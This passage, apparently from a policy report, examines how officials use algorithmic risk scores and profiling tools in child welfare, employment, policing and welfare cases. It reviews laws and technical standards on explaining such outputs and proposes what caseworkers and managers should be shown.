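Another child protection study had a more hopeful result. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that, in a field experiment, access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The researchers suggest that the score may have led workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-scoring children rather than with a stereotype. If so, a low score may help workers question a first impression even without an explanation.

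### What the teams said before they decided

Logs don't contain the conversation that led to a decision. Douglas County, Colorado, recorded some of these conversations during a randomised trial of its risk score, and *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses the transcripts. The recordings cover 41 meetings and 207 reports. A random subset of the reports went to teams with access to the score. These teams read the family's history and the new report and reached a view before opening the score.

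The researchers found two decisions that changed after a team saw a high score. In one, a team was about to close an ambiguous report of physical abuse when it saw a score of 16 and looked again at the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a caseworker to alert colleagues who were already reviewing the family. Otherwise, the teams accepted without question the scores that agreed with them and explained away those that did not. Across the recorded cases, scores were not significantly associated with final decisions.

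The teams often attributed a score to a parent's criminal record, which the model did not use. A list of inputs would have corrected that mistake, but a team that wanted to keep its decision could easily have found another reason. The teams were right to object that the model had no information on whether the family was already seeing a counsellor, or whether the parent with the alarming history still lived with the child.

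The screen also displayed the predicted rate of removal from home for each score. The rate was less than 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20, so about two in three children with the highest score would probably stay at home. Allegheny's screeners seemed to need something close to this rate when they complained about middling scores. But the Douglas County teams discussed only the score from 1 to 20, and one caseworker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means."

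This result counts against the idea that officials would use past outcomes if designers reduced them to a single figure, though earlier evidence had made that seem plausible. The figure may have been too hard to notice beside a large dial, but the county had also given the teams no threshold. A caseworker who knows that 8% of similar children end up in care still has to decide whether 8% is enough for an investigation, and a policy could help with that decision more than a chart could.

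The teams saw the score late, so it could not influence their first judgment. But by then they had nearly finished the case and mostly wanted confirmation. A manager who looked only at the final decisions could not tell whether a team had considered and rejected the score or barely looked at it.

### Officials who almost never disagreed

Staff follow the recommendations of other systems much more often. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software that assigned each unemployed person to one of three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Counsellors asked a set of questions, entered the answers and saw the resulting profile. They could change it but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015).

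Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software returns a risk level that affects how much protection the woman gets. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the software's rating in about 95% of cases.

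Neither figure shows how often the officials should have disagreed. If the Polish profiles had been right 99.5% of the time, the counsellors' record would have been nearly ideal, but a questionnaire is very unlikely to predict people's needs that well. The log can also miss disagreement, because a counsellor who dislikes a profile may be able to change an answer and get a different profile, which would count as acceptance. A Spanish officer who thinks a rating is too high has no way to record it, so the system's design itself raises the follow rate.

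### A reason for refusing, none for agreeing

Some agencies ask officials to justify a decision only when they depart from the recommendation. Austria's public employment service planned such a rule for an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. Counsellors could have replaced a score but would have had to give a reason, according to *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), an interview study that used the algorithm as its example and is unrelated to the field experiment of the same name. The service never used the algorithm on real clients and put it on hold in 2021 after privacy objections, so nobody knows how often counsellors would have replaced its scores.

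The UK Home Office applies a similar rule to a tool that identifies immigration cases for enforcement and recommends what to do next. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and published in 2024 show that officials must write an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it.

The effect of such a rule is easy to calculate for an official who cares about getting decisions right but also has other work. Suppose she would spend up to V minutes to turn a wrong decision into a right one, and writing a reason takes c minutes. If she thinks the recommendation has a probability q of being wrong, an override is worth the effort only when

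q × V − c > (1 − q) × V, which means q > ½ + c / 2V

Without the form, she overrides a recommendation whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If V is ten minutes and the form takes four, she overrides only when she is more than 70% sure it is wrong. She therefore accepts a recommendation that she thinks is 60% likely to be wrong, even though she has no undue faith in computers. Someone who saw only the log might wrongly conclude that she has automation bias.

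If an agency required the same four minutes of writing for either choice, the writing time would no longer affect the decision, and the threshold would return to one half. But officials would spend far more time writing in total, because they accept most recommendations.

A one-sided rule can still help. In the second invented office, where staff overrode at random, a form that stopped half the overrides would have saved 20 decisions. The form also gives managers a written reason to check when an override seems to come from prejudice or haste. An on-screen explanation can make officials even more likely to accept a recommendation, because it gives them a reason for accepting, whereas they have to write their own reason for disagreeing.

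Getting someone else's approval for an override is more of a burden than filling in a form, but requiring it doesn't always stop overrides. Allegheny's screeners closed about a third of the reports marked as mandatory investigations, although a supervisor had to approve each closure. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, an analysis of how the Swedish employment service explained its decisions, found that some caseworkers were reluctant to ask the committee that could approve support against the system's advice, because it rarely agreed.

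### The Swedish list and the Swedish letter

The Swedish system assessed whether jobseekers were suited to Prepare and Match, a programme that offered training or guidance from an outside provider. It had two stages, which its explanations mixed up. First, a neural network estimated the jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. Then a set of thresholds used that chance and the length of her current unemployment to place her in one of three groups: too near the job market to need the programme, suitable for it, or too far from the job market to benefit.

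Berman and colleagues report that caseworkers saw the recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors, but not a chart of the thresholds. The agency adjusted the thresholds to meet its enrolment targets, so a jobseeker could be rated suitable in March and unsuitable in June even if nothing in her file had changed. The caseworker could not have learned the reason from any ranking of her characteristics. The system also reversed some decisions close to a threshold at random so that the agency could study the programme's effects, and a truthful explanation of those decisions would have had to mention chance.

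The letters to jobseekers listed four factors. The first was always the length of unemployment, because the template put it there. The software chose the other three with LIME, the feature-attribution method that also produced the pluses and minuses in the European Commission's hiring experiment. The letters presented the factors as reasons for the decision, but LIME was used to explain the estimated chance of finding work.

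*Too Far Away from the Job Market* gives an example of the confusion this can cause. A 50-year-old has been out of work for two weeks, and the model puts her chance of finding a job at 40%. The system refuses her a place because she is too near the job market. Her age lowered the 40%, so it counted in favour of giving her help. The letter would nevertheless list age among the factors that "contributed" to the assessment, and she would probably conclude that the agency had refused her because she was 50. (Jobseekers received a written statement of a refusal only if they asked for one.)

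A letter from another Swedish agency, the Social Insurance Agency, gave the kind of detail that the employment service's letter left out. It told a man that half disability compensation requires a work capacity reduced by at least half, that he had worked 24 hours a week for over three months, and that he could therefore receive no more than a quarter. He can check the hours against his payslips, argue that the work was unusually light, or see roughly what would have changed the result. The employment service's letter named "your unemployment duration" without saying how long it was, so a jobseeker could not spot a wrong date. The service's caseworkers had similar trouble with their longer list, and some told its evaluators that they could not tell what had determined a decision.

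The analysis suggests replacing the four factors with a plain statement that a statistical tool estimates the need for support, the agency's current criteria sort people into three groups, and the caseworker agrees with the result. This would be more honest, but it would give a jobseeker less to dispute unless the letter also included a number. The paper proposes including, for example, a need for support of 4 on a scale of 0 to 10, where the programme takes people who score 3 to 7.

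The agency had other information that could have helped caseworkers more than either version. Among jobseekers who were still unemployed after six months, the system had identified 87% of those with disabilities as needing support, but only 47% of young people. A caseworker who knows this has good reason to ask more questions when the system classifies a 22-year-old as able to manage alone, but could not have learned it from any of the ten factors.

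### Five hazards in Rotterdam

*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a good explanation could achieve in the case of a model that Rotterdam used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The model drew on 315 inputs and led to 22% of the city's investigations in 2019. The city stopped using it in 2021. Journalists who later obtained the model found that it selected people from vulnerable groups, such as single mothers, more often than expected.

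The researchers used a method from safety engineering. They mapped who gave instructions and information to whom and looked for points where the process could fail. For each point, they asked whether the best imaginable explanation of the model would help.

| Hazard | How it could arise in Rotterdam | Would an explanation of the model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | The inputs included subjective judgments and possible stand-ins for protected characteristics | Not enough. People with legal and practical knowledge have to decide which inputs are acceptable |
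| Misunderstood results | Staff could not see why the model had chosen someone, so they had little basis for objecting | Yes, in part |
| Secrecy about selection | The city did not tell recipients that a model had selected them | No. The city has to tell them |
| Late complaints | Recipients depend on the benefit and may be afraid to complain | Yes, in part, if it tells them what they could do to change the result |
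| Repeated investigations | The model could choose the same person again after an investigation had found nothing wrong | No. Staff have to check how recently the city investigated them |

An explanation could reasonably reduce two of the five hazards. This doesn't mean it would reduce the harm by 40%, because the researchers used documents to work out what could go wrong and did not count how often it did. A different team might also have divided the process into four hazards or eight. The individual rows are the useful part of the exercise. For example, it is hard to see how even a perfect list of influences could have informed a recipient who did not know that a model was involved.

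Even the two favourable rows have difficulties. The model's 315 inputs form 49,455 possible pairs, and the "single mother" profile that the journalists tested combined about five inputs, so nobody can check every combination for bias. When the researchers generated counterfactual explanations for the model, some required changes to as many as 70 inputs, which doesn't help a recipient who wants to know what to do differently. A simpler type of model with the same 315 inputs would have been nearly as hard to follow.

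The city's data scientists had built tools to test whether the model affected some groups more than others, but the staff who ran the model never used them. One team selected people and another investigated them, and it is unclear whether the investigators knew which selections came from the model. An explanation shown to the first team might never have reached the investigator who met the recipient.

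### Robodebt: a calculation anyone could follow

Rotterdam's model was too complicated for its users to understand, but Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, caused harm with simple division. The government compared what welfare recipients had reported earning with their annual income in tax records. Where it had no other information, it divided the annual figure evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and demanded repayment if the result suggested an overpayment.

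Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. Her truthful reports of zero income look false against that average, so the system calculates a debt for every fortnight in which she received benefits. But under Australian law, her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight.

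An explanation of this calculation would have been short, complete and faithful. It could have helped some recipients to see what had gone wrong, but they would still have had to find payslips from several years earlier, because the scheme had shifted the work of disproving a debt onto them. Previously, staff had often checked a discrepancy with the employer before raising a debt. Even an official who fully understood the average could not have corrected it without pay details from the recipient or the employer.

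The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that the government had used it to pursue hundreds of thousands of people for debts that it had no legal basis to calculate by averaging. The responsible department's lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not appear to be consistent with the law.

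## What laws, government rules and standards require officials to be told

Robodebt broke ordinary welfare law, so Australia did not need a law about AI to forbid it. Most of the rules that governments have written specifically for AI systems are newer. These rules require information to be given to the official who acts on a recommendation, the citizen it affects, or an auditor who checks the system. Citizens and auditors usually get something specific, such as the main factors in a decision or a file of test results, while officials mostly get training and a general promise that they will be able to interpret the output.

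### Five articles of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services. The counsellor's risk rating would probably qualify as high-risk, but a chatbot that only finds passages in a policy manual might not. The European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to finish them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

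The Act separates the provider, which supplies a system, from the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own tool is both.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups. For the Swedish employment tool, that could have included its poor record of identifying young people who needed support. This information is close to what a caseworker needs, but the provider has to give it only to the agency, and Article 13 does not require the agency to show any of it on the caseworker's screen.

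Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. Its aim, as quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

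Someone can be aware of automation bias without avoiding it. An Allegheny screener who agreed with a high score because managers were watching the override rate may have known exactly what she was doing. The requirement to "correctly interpret" is more demanding but ambiguous. It should help the Douglas County caseworker who did not know what a score of 12 meant, but it may not cover the harder question of whether 12 was right for that family. A provider could therefore plausibly meet the requirement with a technical explanation.

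The power to override is clearer, and it appears to conflict with systems like Spain's VioGén, in which an officer can raise a risk level but not lower it. The police could argue that this restriction is proportionate when a woman's life may depend on the rating.

Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The requirement for authority may prove the most useful, because some Swedish caseworkers could not go against the tool without asking a committee. The agency must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. An employment office that kept its logs for only six months would delete its ratings before it could find out which claimants were still unemployed after a year.

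Article 86 lets someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision demand an explanation from the deployer, even if an official made the decision. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help officials indirectly, since an agency cannot honestly describe the role of a rating unless it knows what the counsellor did with it.

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers every AI system, including chatbots that are not high-risk. It used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this requirement. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Legislators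 made the change partly to reduce the burden on small companies, but it also applies to large benefits agencies. An agency could probably comply by running a yearly webinar, without ever checking what its staff had learned.

### Waiting until 2030

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86, but it postponed the first three. They will apply to systems for listed uses, such as benefits and policing, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union said the main reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

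Public agencies get longer to comply for systems they already have. An employment office that starts using a profiling tool in November 2027 has until 2 August 2030, unless the tool's design changes significantly. A neighbouring office that introduces a new tool in January 2028 has to comply from the first day. But the grace period covers every copy of a type and model that was on the market before the deadline, so the second office could apparently get the same extension by buying the tool the first office uses.

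In October 2026, Article 4 is therefore the only one of these duties towards officials in force. Article 86 was not postponed and formally took effect in August, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet. The rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, and the exemption for existing systems seems to cover Article 86 as well.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Data protection law already gives people a separate right to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her showed very good credit. An expert for the Vienna court thought she needed her own data, the formula and the value the agency had given her for each factor.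 The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that the agency that assessed her might meet the requirement with a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that some information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she can see.

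The phrase "actually applied" sets a high standard. The Swedish employment service's letters would be hard to defend under it because they left out the thresholds used to sort people into groups.

An agency might not avoid the duty by having an official sign each decision, even though the ruling is about decisions that a computer makes alone. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the same court had ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Polish counsellors almost never changed the profiles their software produced, so a court that applied the same reasoning to a public agency might decide that their signatures made no difference. In the credit cases, however, the score came from a separate company.

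None of this entitles the official to an explanation. An agency that has to prepare a counterfactual for the citizen could also show it to the counsellor. He would then know which entry to check, but not how often ratings like this one are wrong.

### Canada, the United States and Norway

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019, covers federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients. An agency fills in a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision, and the client must receive a plain-language explanation with it. The explanation must cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and how to interpret it, and the main factors in the decision.

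Officials get documentation about the system and, at the higher levels, compulsory training. The directive is far more specific about what the client must be told after a decision than about what the official should see before making it. In a well-designed system the two would overlap, but an agency could also generate the client's explanation after the decision, just for the letter.

In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) from the White House budget office sets requirements for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can qualify even if a human oversees it. Agencies must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators to interpret and act on its output. They must also give the people affected access to human review and a chance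 to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and they must stop using any system that does not, unless they have a waiver.

The memorandum does not specify what an operator should see beside a recommendation. It also does not bind the states and counties that employed the workers in the Allegheny and Colorado studies.

Norway's data protection authority looked more closely at what officials need. In 2022 it reported on a project from its "sandbox", a scheme in which it advises on real projects. The project came from NAV, the national labour and welfare agency, whose advisers have to decide several months into a person's sick leave whether to call a meeting with the employee and employer. NAV wanted a model to predict who would still be off work some weeks later, so that advisers could avoid unnecessary meetings.

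According to the report, the adviser herself needs an explanation because she has to know how much weight to give the prediction. If she simply follows it every time, the decision may be automatic in practice. The report is one of the few official documents to treat the adviser's judgment as a reason for explaining a prediction. But it covers only one project, and it left open the more basic question of whether NAV had a clear enough legal basis to train the model on past sick-leave records.

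### Six kinds of explanation in the United Kingdom

British guidance has the most detailed list of explanation types. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published it with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. *Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021) summarises its six types. The guidance is meant for explaining decisions to the people they affect, so the last column of this table is an attempt to apply each type to an official.

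| Type | What it covers | What an official could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | Spotting a wrong or irrelevant entry |
| Responsibility | Who developed and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review | Knowing where to report a suspicious rating |
| Data | What data went into the decision, and how | Seeing which facts are missing |
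| Fairness | Steps to avoid bias, and whether the person received equitable treatment | Taking extra care with groups the system serves badly |
| Safety and performance | Steps to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | Deciding how much contrary evidence to require |
| Impact | Steps to consider and monitor the effects on people and society | Judging whether the recommended help is likely to work |

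The six descriptions cover much more than a list of influential inputs, which would belong under "rationale". But three of them, fairness, safety and performance, and impact, describe steps that the organisation took. Leslie and Briggs distinguish process-based explanations, which show that the organisation followed good practice, from outcome-based ones, which clarify a particular result. An office could describe its accuracy tests at length without telling a caseworker how often the system was wrong.

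The full guidance also asks organisations to train staff who use a system's results about the limits of AI and the risks of trusting it too much or too little. The guidance is not a statutory code, and the ICO put it under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025. The Act allows decisions without "meaningful human involvement" in more circumstances, as long as people can learn about the decision, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Central government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools, which mainly helps journalists, researchers and the public.

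### Technical standards

Laws tend to leave the details to technical standards. These standards could specify how to test an explanation, but most existing ones do not.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. Its first three principles are that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that the intended recipients should understand these explanations, and that the explanations should correctly reflect how the system works. The fourth, *knowledge limits*, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident. This principle is probably the most useful to officials, because a profiling tool that followed it would not rate a claimant who was unlike anyone in its training data. The report discusses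 ways to measure whether people understand an explanation but does not set a pass mark.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025 by the two main international standards bodies, describes what different groups may want from an explanation and which methods could provide it. It is a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. An agency could use it to choose a method, but would still have to check whether the method helped its staff.

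IEEE 7001, which an engineers' association published in 2022, is easier to check. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, the public and accident investigators. For users, level 1 is roughly a manual with examples. At level 3, users can ask for an immediate explanation of what the system has just done, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. An assessor can confirm that these functions exist, but a caseworker could use both and still be unable to tell a right recommendation from a wrong one.

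The European standards could matter more, because a provider that follows them will generally be able to presume that it has met the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1. Its final text could require providers to measure whether overseers "correctly interpret" an output, or it could let them just document the tools they supply for that purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum cites delays to the standards as one of the main reasons for the Omnibus.

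### Who has to be told what

| Text | The official | The person affected | An auditor or regulator | Does it require a test of whether explanations improve officials' decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Support for AI literacy; for high-risk systems, the means and training to interpret and override outputs | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Technical documentation and logs | No |
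| EU data protection law, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Nothing specific | The procedure and principles actually applied | Any information that the organisation says it must keep secret | No |
| Canada's directive | Documentation, plus training at higher levels | A plain-language explanation, in most detail at higher levels | A published impact assessment | No, but agencies must test for bias |
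| US memorandum M-25-21 | Training to interpret and act on the output | Human review and appeal | An impact assessment and monitoring | No, but agencies must test the system before use |
| ICO and Turing guidance | Training on limits and biases | Six types of explanation | Evidence of how the organisation chose and gave explanations | No |
| NIST's four principles | An explanation that suits the recipient | The same | The same | No |
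| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Methods to choose from | The same | The same | No |
| IEEE 7001 | Five levels, from a manual to continuous explanation | Separate levels for the public | Separate levels for certifiers and investigators | No, it checks for features |
| European draft standards | Still in preparation | Still in preparation | Still in preparation | Undecided |

The entries under "official" cover officials' general preparation much more than the individual cases they handle. Training can teach a counsellor that a tool works poorly for young claimants, but unless the screen also shows this, he has to remember it when he meets a 22-year-old claimant eighteen months later.

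Regulators have stronger powers to get answers. The Omnibus allows the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to enter business premises, question staff and order explanations of the systems it supervises. But national authorities will supervise most public agencies. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation "in accessible language" through those authorities.

The European Union now also lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. An agency could use such data to check whether its tool makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another, and then warn its caseworkers, but the Omnibus does not require it to run this check.

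### Putting explanations in the contract

An agency doesn't have to wait for a standard if it can write its own requirements into a contract. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that agencies often leave the interaction between staff and AI to the supplier. They propose five groups of requirements:

- **Transparency and explainability:** what the system must explain, to whom (users, supervisors or auditors), and when.
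- **Human oversight and control:** where a person must confirm a decision, how to override the system, and whom to approach when it behaves oddly.
- **Competence and cognitive load:** training, clear feedback, and limits on how much staff must take in when time is short.
- **Accountability and traceability:** records of inputs, outputs, reasons and model versions.
- **Adaptivity and predictability:** approval of updates, and notice to users when the system's behaviour changes.

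The last group covers caseworkers' need to know when a tool changes, which the laws on explanation largely overlook. A contract could require the supplier to tell caseworkers about a change like the Swedish tool's moving thresholds before they have to explain its effects to a jobseeker.

Abbasi and colleagues then turn each principle into a requirement and each requirement into a clause. For example, "transparency" becomes a duty to give users an understandable explanation of each recommendation. The agency can make the clause compulsory, use it to compare bids, or make meeting it a condition of accepting the finished product. Representative users would try the system on realistic scenarios before the agency accepts it.

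The proposal brings officials into the test, which no standard in force does in a comparable way, but it does not specify what they must achieve. If the test only checks whether ten caseworkers can find the explanation and say it makes sense, most of the displays in earlier trials would pass, including those that did not improve decisions. To learn whether the explanation helps, the agency would need to include some wrong recommendations and count how many the caseworkers caught. Abbasi and colleagues describe their work as conceptual and leave empirical validation for later.

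They identify a failure that a purely legal check could miss, in which an override function is "technically present but practically unusable" because of a bad interface or a lack of time. One of their sample clauses requires that staff be able to override every recommendation and that the system log both the recommendation and the final decision. A system would satisfy that clause even if overriding a recommendation took four minutes and accepting it took one click.

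### Green's case against human-oversight rules

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green thinks that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm, and others require officials' involvement to be "meaningful".

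Green reviews evidence that people are generally bad at the job these policies give them: they follow wrong advice, reject right advice, and do not reliably improve when they see an explanation. He then argues that the policies legitimise tools that agencies should not be using. A city that buys a dubious risk score can reassure critics that a trained official always makes the final decision. If the score harms someone, the city can blame the official, who did not choose the score and may have had only two minutes to question it.

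*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a practitioner who said that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea".

The first step is too sweeping. Allegheny's screeners followed the tool less often when its score was wrong, and they could check the score against the family's records and often the caller's account. Many participants in laboratory experiments have no such information.

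But the second step requires only that the law does not distinguish good oversight from bad, not that officials fail everywhere. The two invented offices described earlier each overrode 5% of their recommendations, one by catching mistakes and the other at random. Both could have a trained staff, a working override button, complete logs and a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, and both could pass an inspection under Articles 14 and 26.

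### Can testing and institutional duties fix this?

Defenders of oversight can answer that it fails when an agency treats it as one person's job. They can propose that agencies give the official authority, time and a record of the tool's mistakes, make managers answerable for the results, and test the whole arrangement. The law already requires some of this. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires support as well as competence, and under Article 27 public bodies that use high-risk systems will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how human oversight will work, but an agency can do this without showing that the oversight is effective. The European Union has asked the AI Office for a questionnaire template to simplify the task.

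Testing would close that gap. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* explains, a checklist takes few resources, but oversight that achieves nothing may still pass it. An experiment with overseers can measure whether oversight works, but it takes far more resources, and its results depend on the setting. A result from a quiet office may not hold after the model is updated or unemployment rises. Regulators would have to decide when an agency must test again.

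Green would accept much of this. He proposes replacing human oversight with *institutional* oversight, in which an agency must justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would review that case before the tool went into use. Both sides want tests and differ mainly over who has to prove what, and when. The AI Act lets an agency use a system with suitable staff once the provider has shown that it meets the technical requirements, whereas Green would require good evidence from the agency before it could start.

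The stricter order seems right for decisions such as removing a child from home or cutting off a benefit. It would be excessive for a chatbot that finds pages in a manual, which an agency could try out cautiously while it collected the evidence. A test protects people only if failing it has consequences. The American memorandum comes closest to ensuring this, because it requires agencies to stop using high-impact systems that do not comply. But an agency could train every operator and meet the other requirements without finding out whether the operators catch any of the system's mistakes.

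## Designing a standard and the trials to support it

No rule in force specifies what information an official should see beside a recommendation, or requires an agency to find out whether that information improves decisions. A standard could do both. The one sketched here combines the findings so far, but no standards body has proposed it and nobody has tested it as a whole.

The standard needs two lists, because a counsellor and a manager watch for different things. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that 20 researchers drew up after a seminar, divides oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers check individual outputs and can override them. Systemic overseers look at results across many cases and can change the system or how staff use it. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. In an employment office, the counsellor does the real-time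 work and the manager does the systemic work. An auditor could do most of the compliance work from the manager's records.

### What the caseworker would see

The table applies the caseworker's list to the invented counsellor, whose 47-year-old claimant has a rating of "high risk of long-term unemployment".

| Required content | On the counsellor's screen | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system predicted, and for when | "Estimate: still out of work in twelve months. This is not an estimate of whether the programme would help her." | Allegheny's screeners were unsure how to combine a two-year forecast with an allegation made that morning |
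| How often it is wrong in similar cases | "Of 100 people of similar age and work history with this rating, 38 found work within the year." | Caseworkers in Los Angeles could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one |
| Which facts are missing or out of date | "No data on job offers, health or her own expectations. Training record last updated in 2023." | Allegheny's staff usually disagreed with a score because of something they had learned on the phone |
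| The rule or document that applies | "Offer the programme unless she will start work or study within 90 days", with a link to the guideline | In the Dutch permit experiment, people decided best when they could trace the advice to written rules |
| How to override and report an error | "Keep or change the rating, with one line of reasons either way. Report a wrong entry here; the data team replies within ten days." | Several of Allegheny's staff gave up recording their disagreements because nothing useful came back |

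The evidence for the error figure is the weakest. The Los Angeles experiment shows that caseworkers lack this information, but not that they would use it, and the child welfare teams in Douglas County ignored a similar figure on their own screen. They may have done so because a rate means little without a comparison. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) found that about 15% of German jobseekers' cases last more than a year. If the invented office is similar, the counsellor could read that 62 in 100 people like this claimant stay out of work for more than a year, against 15 in 100 overall. He would then know that the rating is informative but often wrong.

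A note of missing facts should change with the case, because an official who sees the same four gaps listed for every claimant will soon stop reading it. Gaube and colleagues give an example in which software scores recorded job interviews. The software transcribes poorly when the sound is bad, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, so the hiring manager gets a warning about the sound quality and transcription errors in a particular recording. The manager can then tell when to set the score aside without knowing how the model weighed the answers.

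The list leaves out the most influential inputs, although Colorado's screeners found these more helpful than anything else they saw. In the six-centre experiment, counsellors who saw a list of these inputs made no better decisions overall. An agency could add one to help staff catch wrong entries, but only if it passes the same test as everything else on the screen.

Gaube and colleagues also set out five conditions for overseeing a system successfully. The right information has to be available, and the official has to notice it, interpret it correctly, be able to act on it, and have an action that is practical at the time. The systems described earlier failed at different points:

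- Swedish caseworkers did not have the chart of thresholds that decided who got a place.
- The Douglas County teams had removal rates on the screen but never discussed them.
- One caseworker there noticed a score of 12 and did not know what it meant.
- Some Swedish caseworkers disagreed with a recommendation but needed a committee's approval to depart from it.
- An official who needs four minutes to override and one click to agree may sensibly not bother.

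Clearer wording would help the caseworker with the 12, but not someone who needs a committee's permission. A standard for explanations should therefore include the fifth item in the table, even though that item doesn't explain the recommendation.

### What the manager would see

The manager's figures below are also invented. They cover 2,000 high ratings from a year whose outcomes the office now knows.

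| Required content | In the manager's report | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by group and type of case | 34 in 100 high ratings were wrong: 38 for claimants aged 45 to 54, and 60 for those who had just finished a training course | The Swedish tool identified 87% of disabled jobseekers who needed support, but only 47% of young ones |
| The accuracy of overrides | Counsellors lowered 150 high ratings, and 90 of those claimants found work within the year | Most of the extra loss of accuracy in the six-centre experiment came from ratings that counsellors had changed |
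| Changes over time | The supplier updated the model in March. In April, the share of claimants rated high rose from 20% to 27% | A database fault gave Allegheny's screeners wrong scores for more than a year |
| Conditions for suspending use | Withdraw the rating from any group in which it no longer predicts who stays out of work, and from everyone if counsellors decide worse with it than without it | Rotterdam's data scientists built bias tests that the staff running the model never used |

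The overrides in this office did some good. Counsellors corrected 90 mistakes and made 60 new ones, a net gain of 30. If they had picked the 150 ratings at random, only about 51 of the changes would have been right. (Some claimants who kept a high rating may have found work because of the programme, so the 34% probably overstates the tool's mistakes.)

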